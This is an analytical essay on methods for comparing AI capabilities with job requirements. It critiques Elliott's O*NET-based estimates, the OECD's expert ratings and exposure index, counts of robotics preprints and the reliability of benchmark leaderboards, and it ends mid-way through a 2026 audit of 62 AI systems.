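For the comparison with jobs, Elliott simplified the O\*NET ratings. He grouped the language and reasoning abilities into one cluster and the vision and movement abilities into another, and gave each occupation its highest rating in each cluster. For example, a job that needed level 5 for understanding speech and level 3 for all its other language and reasoning abilities would count as level 5 in that cluster. He then added up employment for each combination of levels and found that about 81 percent of jobs needed no more than level 4 in either cluster.

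To rate the machines, Elliott compared sample tasks with the anchor tasks and judged that research systems were in the middle of the scale in all four areas. They seemed roughly comparable to level 4 and clearly fell short of the higher levels. This implied that most existing jobs might be open to automation once firms had refined and adopted the technology. In the 2017 chapter, he put the share of employment affected at 82 percent and described those occupations as "potentially vulnerable to displacement."

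The exact share depends on how one treats ratings between whole levels. The O\*NET level for an ability is the mean of eight analysts' ratings. In a more recent set of O\*NET results than Elliott used, sales managers' level for understanding speech is 4.38, with a standard error of 0.18. A level 4 machine would meet this requirement if the rating were rounded to 4, but not under a strict cut-off at 4.0. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4.0 to 4.7, so a different group of eight analysts might easily have produced a mean that rounds to 5.

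Using the highest rating in each cluster adds a bias, because when ratings contain some error, the highest is likely to be an overestimate. Some jobs will therefore look more demanding than they are, which by itself would make the 81 percent figure a little too low.

Elliott then linked the sample systems to occupational groups. Sales jobs accounted for 11 percent of employment and needed medium levels of language and reasoning but generally little vision or movement. He cited several systems that held conversations like those in sales, including ones that dealt with customers and gave directions. For the analysis involved in a sale, he cited programs that processed forms or made insurance decisions.

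Jobs in construction, maintenance, production, food service and personal service made up 30 percent of employment. They also need a medium level of vision and movement, but Elliott connected the research to these jobs more loosely. He mentioned the robots that collected trash, delivered drinks and gripped lettuce, and wrote that one could "imagine" factory automation spreading to less controlled workplaces. But gripping lettuce is a small part of a cook's job, and none of the examples comes close to showing a robot doing a whole job of this kind.

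He acknowledged that matching machines to jobs in this way can go wrong in both directions. It can miss something the job requires, such as the common sense a receptionist needs when a customer makes an unexpected request. It can also overlook ways of doing the job without the human ability. The cotton gin, for example, separated seeds from fibre without imitating the fine finger movements of the people who did this by hand.

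### Level 4 tasks and level 4 ability

The least secure step in the estimate is inferring that machines have level 4 ability because these machines did some level 4 tasks. The anchor tasks are meant to help people rate jobs. Crawford, Reeder and colleagues revised the anchors for two other parts of the database in *O\*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates* (2021). When an example was out of date, they replaced it with another task at the same level, even if it involved quite different equipment. This works for rating jobs, because raters need only a general sense of how demanding level 4 is. But a machine that can do one level 4 task may not be able to do another.

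In O\*NET's current wording, the level 4 tasks for movement include threading a needle, walking across a frozen pond and operating a forklift truck in a warehouse. One of Elliott's early systems moved pallets around a factory on its own, which is very close to the forklift task, but it almost certainly could not have threaded a needle. Even the forklift comparison is doubtful, because O\*NET uses that task as an example of coordinating several limbs. A computer-controlled truck doesn't need the limb coordination that a human driver needs to work the pedals, wheel and levers together.

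Rating machines by a single matching task can be badly misleading, as chess shows. O\*NET's level 6 task for visualization, the ability to imagine how things will look after they move or change, is anticipating future moves in a chess game. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so by that task alone machines had reached level 6 before Elliott's sample began. But no chess program could do the level 4 task, which is following a diagram to assemble a metal storage cabinet.

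Elliott himself later warned about this problem. Révai, Staneva and Baret, citing his later work, write that researchers can often train a computer to do a specific task without making it able to do a range of similar ones, which they call overfitting. The OECD's *Setting the stage* notes a related difficulty: tests for people depend on abilities that they don't set out to measure, because nearly everyone has them. Counting the objects in a picture tests whether a person can count, but for a machine the hard part is recognising the objects.

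A level can be defined more exactly than it was in the magazine review. Elliott (2018) describes an OECD literacy test in which adults are at Level 3 if they can answer about two-thirds of the Level 3 questions correctly. They get more than 90 percent of the Level 2 questions right and less than 30 percent of those at Level 4. (These levels do not correspond to O\*NET's.) To apply a rule like this to machines, a researcher would have to choose a set of level 4 tasks in advance and have the same system attempt all of them. The magazines instead described about 40 systems, each doing tasks its builders had chosen.

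The 81 percent estimate therefore also assumes that engineers could combine abilities that existed in separate machines, and that the combined machine would handle the rest of the job as well as it handled the tasks in the articles. Both assumptions might be true for a particular occupation, but Elliott's sample contains little evidence either way.

### From 60 percent to 81 percent

The pilot's share was 60 percent, and much of the increase could come from changes in the method rather than from several years of technical progress. The review used level 4 in all four areas, while the pilot had used 5 for reasoning and 3 for vision and movement. The lower reasoning level puts some jobs out of reach, but the higher levels for vision and movement bring others within reach and probably account for most of the rise, because so many physical jobs need a medium level of both. Robots may have improved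 between the two studies, but Elliott had also added a magazine about robots to his sample.

The results for particular groups changed even more than the total. The pilot's table, reprinted in the National Academies summary, shows projected displacement of 74 percent in education and 12 percent in installation, maintenance and repair. In the 2014 essay, Elliott imagined an economy in which technology had taken over 80 percent of current jobs and the remaining 20 percent had expanded to employ everyone. Maintenance might shrink drastically there while education expanded enormously, the reverse of what the pilot's figures would suggest.

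For maintenance, the higher level for vision and movement is probably enough to explain the change. Education is more surprising, because the pilot had put K-12 teachers at level 4 in both language and reasoning, the same level that the review gave to machines. The most likely explanation is the rule of taking the highest rating in each cluster. Under that rule, a single language or reasoning ability at level 5 puts an occupation out of machines' reach, even if all its other ratings are 4 or lower. If this is what happened, teachers became safe because of how Elliott summarised the ratings for their job.

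### Repeating the study

Elliott called the study exploratory and its results "only suggestive." He argued that researchers should repeat it once or twice each decade, more systematically and in more detail. In the 2017 chapter, he again called for more rigorous versions at the same interval.

He thought regular reviews were worthwhile because the change could be very large and quite fast. The share of Americans working in agriculture fell from roughly 80 percent to a few percent over a century and a half, but the change he had in mind might take only a few decades. The remaining jobs would also require higher levels of ability, and he pointed out that many people find the level 6 tasks difficult too. He suggested that machines might well be able to do those tasks after several more decades of research. Language tasks took much less time. For example, today's language models routinely explain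 advanced genetics to first-year college students, which is a level 6 task.

A more rigorous version would need a much larger sample. If the true share of open-topic language systems rose from 20 to 50 percent between two reviews, a researcher would need about 39 language articles from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is roughly five times as many as Elliott had for each half of his decade. The rules for choosing articles and for summarising job ratings would also have to stay the same across reviews. Elliott changed both between 2007 and 2014, so nobody can say how much of the rise from 60 to 81 percent came from better machines.

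## The OECD's move from articles to expert-rated scales

In 2016, Elliott moved from reviewing magazine articles to asking computer scientists directly what machines could do. He did this for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. To keep the answers comparable, he had every computer scientist judge whether machines could answer the same questions, taken from a test that the OECD gives to adults. In the magazine articles, engineers had picked the tasks that their own machines attempted. The OECD also already knew how well people did on the test questions.

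### Eleven experts and a reading test

The test, the Survey of Adult Skills, covers literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. In one literacy question at Level 3, the middle of five levels, the reader sees a web page about international phone calls and has to say when to use a particular calling code. In a Level 4 question, the reader reads short descriptions of books on genetically modified food and picks the book that criticizes the arguments on both sides.

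Elliott described the literacy exercise in a 2018 article in Issues in Science and Technology. Eleven computer scientists first agreed to judge techniques that researchers had already demonstrated, whether or not anyone had built a product with them. They also allowed for adapting a technique to the test, with up to about a year's work by several people and a budget of no more than $1 million. Elliott compared this to what a large company might spend to automate reading tasks that its staff do often. Each expert judged the questions alone, then the group discussed them, and Elliott averaged the results.

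On average, the experts thought that computers would do about as well as adults at Level 2. The result was still Level 2 when Elliott left out the questions an expert was unsure about, the questions on which the group disagreed, or the experts with the most extreme views.

He also estimated an upper bound in two ways. First, he counted a question as answerable if at least three of the eleven experts thought so, in case only a few of them knew about a new technique. Second, three of the experts predicted what computers would be able to do in ten years. Both estimates put computers close to Level 3. Neither is very firm, because the first gives three over-optimistic experts as much weight as three well-informed ones, and the second depends on three people's forecasts.

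The conclusions about work depend heavily on whether computers are placed at Level 2 or Level 3. In 2012, half of American working-age adults were at Level 2 or below, but only 12 percent were above Level 3. *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017) reported that 62 percent of workers in OECD countries used the three skills daily at a level that computers were "close to reproducing." Another 13 percent used them daily at a higher level, and the remaining 25 percent did not use them every day. These figures almost certainly use the upper bound, Level 3, because only about one in six daily users was better than computers. With a cut-off at Level 2, the share would have been much nearer to half.

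### The second round in 2021

The OECD repeated the exercise in 2021, again with eleven experts, six of them from the first group. According to the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), they thought AI could answer about 80 percent of the 57 literacy questions, 25 percentage points more than in 2016. By their estimate, AI had come close to Level 3 in five years, which three experts in the first group had expected to take ten. The 2021 group expected AI to be able to answer all the questions by 2026.

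The experts had more trouble rating numeracy. On average, they thought AI could solve about two-thirds of the questions, but they disagreed about what kind of AI they were rating. Those who imagined one system that could reason mathematically about all the questions gave lower ratings than those who imagined a separate narrow program for each. The OECD brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning to rate the numeracy test again in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out.

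### What experts add and what readers lose

Experts can judge tasks that nobody has published on. Benchmarks exist mostly where researchers are currently working, as the OECD pointed out, and they seldom include tasks far too easy or far too hard for existing systems. Articles have the same gaps. Using a group of experts also partly addresses Spenner's complaint about the 2007 pilot, in which Elliott made every rating himself.

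Experts can also explain a low rating. They gave AI its lowest numeracy rating on a question about counting packaged bottles in a picture, because the packaging hides many of the bottles from a machine. A reviewer with only a list of published successes and failures might have concluded that AI counts poorly.

Readers can no longer trace a rating back to a machine. Someone who doubts that a robot fetched a bottle of juice can look up the article and see how the contest worked. The literacy ratings describe systems that mostly did not exist, because nobody had spent the year and the million dollars to build them. An expert who was 75 percent confident that AI could answer a question may have had in mind one paper, several papers, or a general impression of the field.

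In 2016 the experts met for only two days, so anyone who knew of a relevant technique could do little more than mention a research article. The second group had two weeks to rate the questions. They also had a mailing list and a four-hour online discussion, after which they could revise their answers. This was a version of the Delphi method, in which experts rate independently, see the group's ratings and then rate again. The method helps experts share what they know, but readers still have to trust the experts' ratings.

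### Nine scales with five levels

The literacy exercise covered only a few of the abilities that people use at work. On 3 June 2025 the OECD released a beta version of a much broader set of measures, the AI Capability Indicators. About 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts developed them over five years, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The indicators consist of nine scales, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

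The levels follow the order in which tasks are hard for AI, unlike O\*NET's anchor tasks, which follow the order in which they are hard for people. The evidence behind the scales varies widely, as the OECD's descriptions of them show:

| Scale | AI's level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Benchmarks for about 20 types of task |
| Social interaction | 2 | Analysis of a few well-known systems |
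| Problem solving | 2 | Benchmarks, human tests and example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | Example systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Three benchmarks, with questions rated for difficulty |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how systems are designed |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and 32 component abilities |
| Manipulation | 2 | 11 benchmark tasks |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Literature, workshops and interviews |

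Where no tests existed, experts used their own judgement, particularly at the upper levels. Kenneth Forbus, who co-wrote the problem-solving scale, and Arthur Graesser, who co-wrote the language scale, had been in both the 2016 and 2021 expert groups for the literacy exercise. Three more of the 2021 experts also helped write scales. This overlap gives the project some continuity, but it also means that any agreement between the studies does not come from independent judges.

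All nine ratings are 2 or 3. The OECD explained that this is an indirect result of how the experts built the scales. They put the steps that AI had already achieved at the bottom and the remaining ones at the top. A 3 for vision and a 3 for creativity therefore don't mean that AI is equally close to human ability in both.

### Reliable performance as the standard

To earn a rating, AI has to perform robustly and reliably at that level, which is a much stricter standard than demonstrating a capability. If a robot cleared a cluttered table once, a reviewer of articles would record the success, but the OECD's experts would want to see the robot do it consistently. Their ratings should therefore rise later than the frontier does. They should be more useful to an employer who wants to know what a machine can do every day, but are less useful for spotting the earliest signs of a new ability.

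The OECD stated its rule for assigning levels in two ways. It wrote in its chapter on method that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the capability up to that level, but in the overview of the ratings it required only most aspects. The experts placed large language models at the threshold between levels 2 and 3 for language. The models sometimes made up facts and reasoned poorly, and they could not keep learning while in use, but they got a 3 because they had most of the other abilities at that level. They would presumably have got a 2 under the stricter wording.

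The experts also applied the rule unevenly. Language models could solve some problems described in everyday words, which is a level 3 ability on the problem-solving scale, but the experts kept that rating at 2 because the models made up facts, which made them too brittle. The experts had rated language at 3 despite the same fault. For creativity, they rated language models at 2 but AI as a whole at 3, citing AlphaZero, a 2017 program that found surprising strategies in chess and other board games. Level 3 on that scale includes integrating ideas across domains, and it is hard to see how a program that plays board games does this.

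Neither version of the rule specifies what success rate counts as reliable, so a system that fails one time in ten might pass with one group of experts but not with another.

### The vision sample

Of the OECD's scales, the vision scale is the closest to Elliott's earlier method of sampling the literature. Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead started from a database of more than 600 computer vision applications and rated 120 of them, over five times the number of vision articles in Elliott's magazine review.

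A level 1 system does one task, such as reading postcodes, almost perfectly in tightly controlled conditions. A level 2 system copes with some variation but is still specialised, like software that keeps a car in its lane. Level 3 includes the vision system of a high-end self-driving car, which tracks other vehicles and pedestrians while reading the road and the weather. A robot that does many different jobs in a kitchen would be at level 4, and a level 5 system would see as well as a person in any conditions.

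Half of the 120 applications were at level 2, and many were at levels 1 and 3. Only three reached level 4, and none reached level 5. The authors also rated 32 component abilities, such as locating objects and analysing motion, using their own reading of the literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT 4o. A third of the abilities were at level 2, and most of the rest were at levels 1 and 3. They concluded that level 3 was the highest level at which AI performed robustly.

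They treated the two sets of ratings as converging evidence, but the sets are not fully independent because the same authors contributed to both. ChatGPT's answers about the state of computer vision add little, because they depend on what people had written about it before the model's training ended.

The choice of applications matters more. The sample includes only applications that performed fairly robustly at their own task, and the easiest way to make a vision system robust is to restrict what it has to look at. A postcode reader qualifies easily, while a more general system that sometimes fails may be left out even if it can do far more. The sample therefore probably contains too many specialised systems, which makes the share at level 2 a poor guide to the field as a whole.

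Even a random sample would be an awkward way to find the best systems, because about four-fifths of the database went unrated. If the database had contained 13 applications at level 5, a random draw of 120 from 600 would have missed all of them about one time in 20. A sample is good for showing what is typical, but checking the most impressive systems directly is a better way to find the frontier.

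Without the reliability rule, a rating based on the highest level any system had reached would have put vision at 4, because three applications in this sample reached that level. The OECD rated it 3, explaining that a few systems had limited level 4 abilities but did not perform reliably enough. If it meant these three, the explanation is a little odd, since the authors had chosen the sample for robust performance.

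### Ratings from November 2024

The experts finished their ratings in November 2024, and the OECD published them seven months later. By then, OpenAI had released its o3 reasoning model and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1. The experts had seen only a preview of o1, an earlier reasoning model, and judged that it was still too brittle for level 3 in problem solving.

The OECD planned a first update of its ratings for the beginning of 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts. The update does not seem to have appeared. In June 2026 the project's page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed publications up to 26 May but no revised ratings. The project's main new work in 2026 was on occupations. In April it presented a database of occupations at a conference session, OECD's *AI's Implications for work* (2026), and in May it published a measure of occupations'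 exposure to AI.

The November 2024 ratings are therefore still the latest, and at least the problem-solving rating of 2 is probably out of date. Level 3 covers science and engineering problems like those in standardised tests for people, and Fable 5.2's results in physics and electronics are hard to reconcile with a rating below that.

### The exposure measure of 2026

*The OECD AI Exposure Measure* (OECD, 2026) compares AI's levels on the nine scales with the levels that about 900 occupations require. It gives each occupation an AI Capability Gap index, and a low value means that AI is close to what the job needs.

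The OECD's 2025 plan for the measure includes the example of teachers adapting their methods and materials to different students. The OECD tentatively judged that this task needs level 5 in language and social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI was rated level 3 in language and level 2 in social interaction and problem solving, so it fell short by 2, 3 and 2 levels respectively. The OECD planned to have job experts judge a representative sample of occupations and tasks, then use AI and statistical methods to extend their judgements to the rest.

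InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) and Il Foglio's *In Italia c’è tanta paura per le conseguenze dell’AI ma poco utilizzo* (2026) reported these values for groups of occupations:

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Arts, sports and media | 4.2 |
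| Management | 5.5 |
| Health professionals | 5.7 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* calls the index a total, which suggests it adds up the shortfalls on the nine scales. If so, even the 6.4 for community and social service averages only about 0.7 of a level per scale. Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeepers and data entry keyers are at or near zero. Chief executives, judges, psychiatrists and firefighters are among the occupations furthest from AI.

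"Current AI" in this index presumably means AI as the experts rated it in November 2024. InvestmentNews reports that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, business, finance and parts of management. After two years of rapid progress, that scenario may describe late 2026 better than the published ranking does.

Elliott's 2014 essay divides jobs more coarsely than the 2026 ranking, into those within reach of machines and the rest. As far as the two can be compared, they mostly agree. Elliott put sales, production and food service within reach of machines, and all three are near the exposed end of the 2026 ranking. Education, which Elliott had imagined expanding enormously, is near the other end.

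The clearest difference is in physical work. In 2014 Elliott included construction and maintenance among the jobs within reach, but Il Foglio reports that the OECD now places physical work in non-standardised settings among the hardest for AI to match. In 2014 a single rating above the cut-off also put a job out of reach, whereas in the new index a shortfall of one level on one scale adds only a little to the gap.

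The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Elliott manages the OECD project and both studies use O\*NET data to describe jobs. Measures built in other ways can reverse the order. An earlier OECD chapter listed managers and chief executives among the people most exposed to progress in AI. Daily Tribune's *ILO flags limits of AI job exposure data* (2026) reports that an International Labour Organization brief found that recent measures tend to show high exposure in management, finance and computing as well as in administrative work.

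Much of the conflict probably arises because the measures define exposure differently. A measure of how much AI's progress affects a job will rank managers high, because they spend their days on language and reasoning, where AI has improved fastest. The gap index ranks them as safe because the job also demands more than AI could reliably do in 2024. Both rankings can be right, since a manager may use AI for half of the day's tasks and still be hard to replace.

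The OECD does not present the index as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether firms adopt the technology. Il Foglio applied the OECD's approach to Italian data and estimated that about 1.8 million office workers are exposed in theory. In 2025, only 16.4 percent of Italian firms with at least ten employees used AI.

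## What paper counts and collected benchmark scores show

Expert ratings like the OECD's take years to produce. Software can count papers, or collect the scores printed in them, much faster and can cover thousands of systems.

### Fifty thousand robotics preprints

*The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) covers nearly 50,000 papers that researchers posted between 2015 and early 2026 in the robotics category of arXiv, a large open archive of preprints. They posted 80 in the first quarter of 2015 and over 3,100 in the first quarter of 2026. That is a 39-fold rise in 11 years, which gives a doubling time of

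11 / log₂(3,100 / 80) ≈ 11 / 5.28 ≈ 2.1 years.

The survey gives a doubling time of about three years, which may describe recent growth but doesn't fit the whole period. At that rate, 80 papers a quarter would have grown to only about 1,000. Steady doubling every 2.1 years would have produced about 38,000 papers in total, well short of the number in the survey, so growth was probably fastest in the early years and has since slowed.

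Neither figure measures the rate of progress in robotics. The count depends on how many people work in the field, how often they write, and how many of them choose to post on arXiv. The survey leaves out papers that appear only in closed databases such as IEEE Xplore, so if a laboratory published only there in 2015 but now also posts preprints, its output seems to have risen from zero. Submissions also vary strongly by season. They peak in March and September, around the deadlines of the field's two main conferences, and are lowest in January.

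The survey was about sustainability. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, read the full text of every paper and noted whether the paper mentioned any social or ecological impact. The share of papers that did so stayed at around 7 percent over the decade. Their number rose, but mainly because roboticists published more papers, so the rise isn't evidence that they had become more concerned about such impacts. Counts of papers on robot hands, or on the failures of language models, should likewise be divided by the total number of papers in the field. Even a growing share would show only that more of the field was working on the subject.

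The exercise cost about $250, or half a cent per paper. At that price, a reviewer could use a model to identify what each robot did and under what conditions, which would address Elliott's question much more directly than a count does.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted papers by topic instead of by date. In data from July 2021 it found 477 clusters of related papers in which both robotics and AI were prominent. One cluster of 271 papers deals largely with humanoid robots, and one of its most central papers is about a humanoid pushing a heavy load on a cart. That paper's central position shows that researchers care about the problem, but readers would need the paper itself to learn how heavy the load was or whether the robot fell over. Another cluster, which includes work on robots that help disabled children play, grew by 120 percent in a year. It contains only 215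 papers, so a few busy laboratories could account for much of the growth.

### When papers become cheaper to write

In October 2026 arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions in all subjects had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope." *MetaLead* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) put the archive's earlier growth at about 10 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes about seven years. Despite the limit, submissions reached a new record of 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported.

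Some of the recent growth in paper counts is therefore probably because language models have made papers easier to write. That growth is evidence of progress in language models, but the number of robotics preprints could double for this reason without any improvement in robots.

The limit also makes paper counts from before and after it harder to compare. A group that would have posted three short papers in a month may now combine them, wait, or submit the third from a colleague's account. Anyone who extends the robotics series past October 2026 will have to work out how much of any change comes from the limit. The survey's series ends about six months earlier, so the limit does not affect it.

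### Counting as a measure of attention

Paper counts are more useful when the aim is to measure attention. In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) wanted to find out which jobs AI research was most relevant to. They considered using benchmark scores but decided against it because benchmarks have different metrics and progress on them often comes in jumps, which makes gains hard to compare across benchmarks. They instead measured research intensity, meaning how much people in AI were writing about each benchmark.

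Their source was AITopics, an archive of news stories, blog entries, conference papers and journal articles kept by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They searched it for each of 328 benchmarks, counted the documents per year, and converted each year's counts into shares that add up to 100 percent.

To get from benchmarks to jobs, they used a list of 14 cognitive abilities, such as visual processing, navigation and communication. AI specialists marked the abilities that each benchmark absolutely requires. Six annotators did the same for 59 tasks that people do at work, and an ability counted if at least two of them had marked it. Writing letters or emails, for example, requires comprehension and communication. O\*NET and two surveys of workers, one of them the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, then showed how much of each task 119 occupations involve. The exposure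 of an occupation is

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₄a₁₄,

where each a is the research intensity for one ability and each w is that ability's share of what the occupation requires. The 14 shares add up to 1. An occupation scores high if it relies mostly on the abilities that people in AI write about most.

Tolan and colleagues found that office clerks, doctors and teachers were more exposed than cleaners, waiters and shop salespeople. They stressed that exposure in this sense does not mean replacement, and thought AI would help the more exposed workers more often than replace them.

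They also wrote that research intensity does not indicate progress. Yet they assumed that high intensity corresponds to breakthroughs or significant progress that could soon lead to real applications. Without that assumption, the job ranking is of little use for predicting the near future. Low intensity is especially hard to interpret because researchers neglect both solved problems and problems that are far too hard. Physical abilities had low intensity partly because there were few robotics benchmarks, which are difficult to build and maintain.

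Between 2008 and 2018, the shares for visual processing and for attention and search clearly rose. Those for comprehension and for quantitative reasoning fell slightly, although they remained among the higher ones. The years since then offer a rough test of whether such trends predict where AI will advance. AI advanced most in language and reasoning, whereas extrapolating the trends would have suggested vision.

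Another possible problem is that the search for the board game Go also counted documents that merely used the verb "go." In one of the published graphs, Go had an average normalised share of 0.17 between 2009 and 2018, against 0.03 for ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that did much to launch modern AI. The share for Go did not rise over the decade, although the program AlphaGo made headlines around the world in 2016.

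### How Papers with Code built its leaderboards

Tolan and colleagues took some of their benchmarks from Papers with Code, a free website that collected benchmark scores. Its main product was the leaderboard, which ranked published systems by their scores on one benchmark. Each entry recorded the task, dataset, metric and score, and linked to the paper and to the code if the researchers had released it.

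*Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a 2019 Stanford workshop where Robert Stojnic, one of the site's creators, explained how it worked. Software gathered papers and programs and matched them. It also helped to extract results from the papers, but people still labelled the tasks and datasets by hand. By 2020 the site had more than 120,000 papers and over 2,500 leaderboards. About 23,000 of the papers, roughly one in five, came with a program, so readers could not check most of the papers by running a supplied program. Stojnic asked whether a fully autonomous agent could one day read the papers and keep the leaderboards up to date.

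Meta, which had acquired the original site, shut it down in July 2025. The old address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Papers with Code* (2026), a page by the rival service Codesota. Coursera notes that the data are still publicly available.

In May 2026, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team revived PapersWithCode at a new address. In *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, Niels (2026) explained that when someone submits a paper, AI adds the task, the methods, a link to the code and the results. A week after the launch, the site had about 3,000 results. Niels began with models that work with Transformers, Hugging Face's software library. This is a practical start, but it favours models that anyone can download, and the leading companies do not release their best models in that form.

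### One result in twelve

A leaderboard normally keeps only the best result from each paper. To measure how much this leaves out, Timmer and colleagues recorded every result in 43 machine-learning papers, except those shown only in graphs. They collected 3,568 results, about 12 times the 295 top results an earlier team had recorded from the same papers.

More than half of these (1,919) were for baselines, the existing methods that researchers compare with their own. Another 840 were for variations on the proposed method, many of which did worse than the main version. Ordinary leaderboards omit all these scores, so readers cannot tell how many attempts failed or how close the older methods came. In one example of picking out names in text, the top two scores are 91.62 and 90.32, while a baseline reaches 90.20. A company choosing software might well prefer the baseline if it is cheaper to run.

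Timmer and colleagues also tested how well language models from 2024 and 2025 could extract the results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 99 percent of the scores when it could choose the task, dataset and metric from lists. Matching each score to the right description was harder. A complete entry needed the correct score, task, training data, test data, metric and type of experiment. F1 combines the share of true entries a model finds with the share of its own entries that are correct. On complete entries, Gemini's F1 was 49 out of 100 with the lists and 25 without them. The best model without the lists, OpenAI's o4-mini, reached 30.

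The scoring was strict, and some of the mistakes were trivial, such as adding the word "test" to a dataset's name. Others came from the papers, including one in which the researchers called a method a baseline in the text but labelled it "Ours" in the table. No model can recover a distinction that the researchers didn't make clear, but the models of late 2026 are far stronger and would probably do much better overall.

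### Records that rise without progress

Suppose 100 research groups each build a system with a true accuracy of 70 percent and test it on 1,000 questions. If the systems make their mistakes at random, the scores will have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. On average, the best of the first ten scores will be about 72.2 percent, and the best of all 100 will be about 73.6 percent. A graph of the record score would rise quickly at first and then more slowly, as it often does when progress is real, even though all the systems were equally accurate.

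Weak baselines can also create an illusion of progress. In 2009 Armstrong and colleagues collected a decade of published results on standard tests for search engines, in which a program has to find the documents relevant to a query. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but together the results gave little evidence that search had improved over the decade. Researchers had usually compared their new method with a mediocre old one, so it could beat its baseline without advancing the field. Only a handful of the new systems beat the best of those originally entered in the tests.

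Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found something similar in 2019 for recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They examined 18 neural-network methods recently presented at leading conferences. With reasonable effort they could reproduce only seven, and six of those were often beaten by simple older methods, such as recommending what similar customers had liked. The older methods needed careful tuning to do this, and researchers have much more reason to tune their own system than the methods they compare it with.

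Language models have made re-testing more important, because their answers vary from one run to the next. In 2025 Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested a group of models trained to reason better about mathematics, all under the same conditions. Scores shifted with the random seed, the wording of the prompt, and even the hardware. Many of the gains credited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for good answers, were much smaller than reported. A popular test, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so a single lucky answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

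This is a reason to distrust small differences between training methods, which made up most of the original leaderboards. It does not cast doubt on the large advances of recent years, such as Fable 5.2's formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a lucky random seed does not explain.

High scores can also mislead. At the Stanford workshop, the linguist Christopher Potts warned that claims of human-level language ability were really claims about scores on narrow benchmarks. A system of that time might fail to complete "Father Chrostmas is also known as" because of the misspelling, which would hardly slow a person down. Current models handle misspellings easily.

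### Two scores for the same model

The same model can have very different scores on what appears to be the same test. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an early language model from Meta, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The 15-point difference came from the software that ran the test. A table that listed the lower score in one row and the higher one in the next would appear to show a large improvement, although the model had not changed.

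Some of these discrepancies are purely arithmetical. Perplexity is a common measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and lower is better. To calculate it, researchers add up the model's prediction errors over the whole text (L), divide by the length of the text (N), and take the exponential:

perplexity = e^(L / N).

Some programs measure the text's length in words and others in tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. For Llama-2-7B, the total error is the same either way, but the perplexity is 8.79 per word and 5.47 per token. Papers often report perplexity without specifying the unit.

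Batzner and colleagues built a shared database of results from papers, leaderboards and test software to make such conflicts visible. By May 2026 it had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. When two sources disagree, the database keeps both scores, along with whatever is known about how each test was run. Often very little is known, and 98 percent of entries lack any information about the service or platform on which the model ran.

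They also re-ran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the scores question by question with the official records. On one test of factual knowledge, about 92 percent of the scores matched, which is roughly what one would expect from models that choose their words partly at random. On a reasoning test, the official records gave a model called Pythia a score of zero because its answers were blank. In the re-run, it answered and got a few right. The zero was due to a technical fault, but in a table of scores it would have looked like a lack of ability. They could not compare the two runs on another test because a change in the data-processing software had led it to select different questions.

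Test results for agents, meaning models that use tools and work through many steps, also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its work. On a benchmark called CORE-Bench Hard, switching from one scaffold to another made one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus much more accurate and another version less accurate. A leaderboard that lists only the model's name cannot show this effect.

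Re-running everything in the store would conservatively cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most published scores will probably never be tested again. AI may change this. Hugging Face (2026) ran a challenge in which participants used coding agents to reproduce papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, one claim at a time. By 17 July, participants had taken all 750 places that came with free computing credit.

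### Costa's audit of 62 systems

To extrapolate AI progress, a forecaster needs reliable scores and a way to relate them to something that can be projected forward, such as the amount of computing power developers use to train their models. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to build such a forecast, but concluded that the public record could not support it without strong extra assumptions and audited the record instead.

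The audit covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa, the sole author, selected them partly for their historical importance and partly because they had the records needed for the planned forecast. They are not a random sample or a complete list, and Costa names four known systems that the audit omits. The percentages therefore describe this collection and could be quite different in another.

Costa wanted to relate training compute to the time horizon measured by METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Only seven of the 62 systems had both figures. The totals in the audit imply this breakdown:

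| Type of system | Both figures | Compute only | Time horizon only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 7 | 1 | 19 | 27 |
| Open-weight | 0 | 35 | 0 | 35 |

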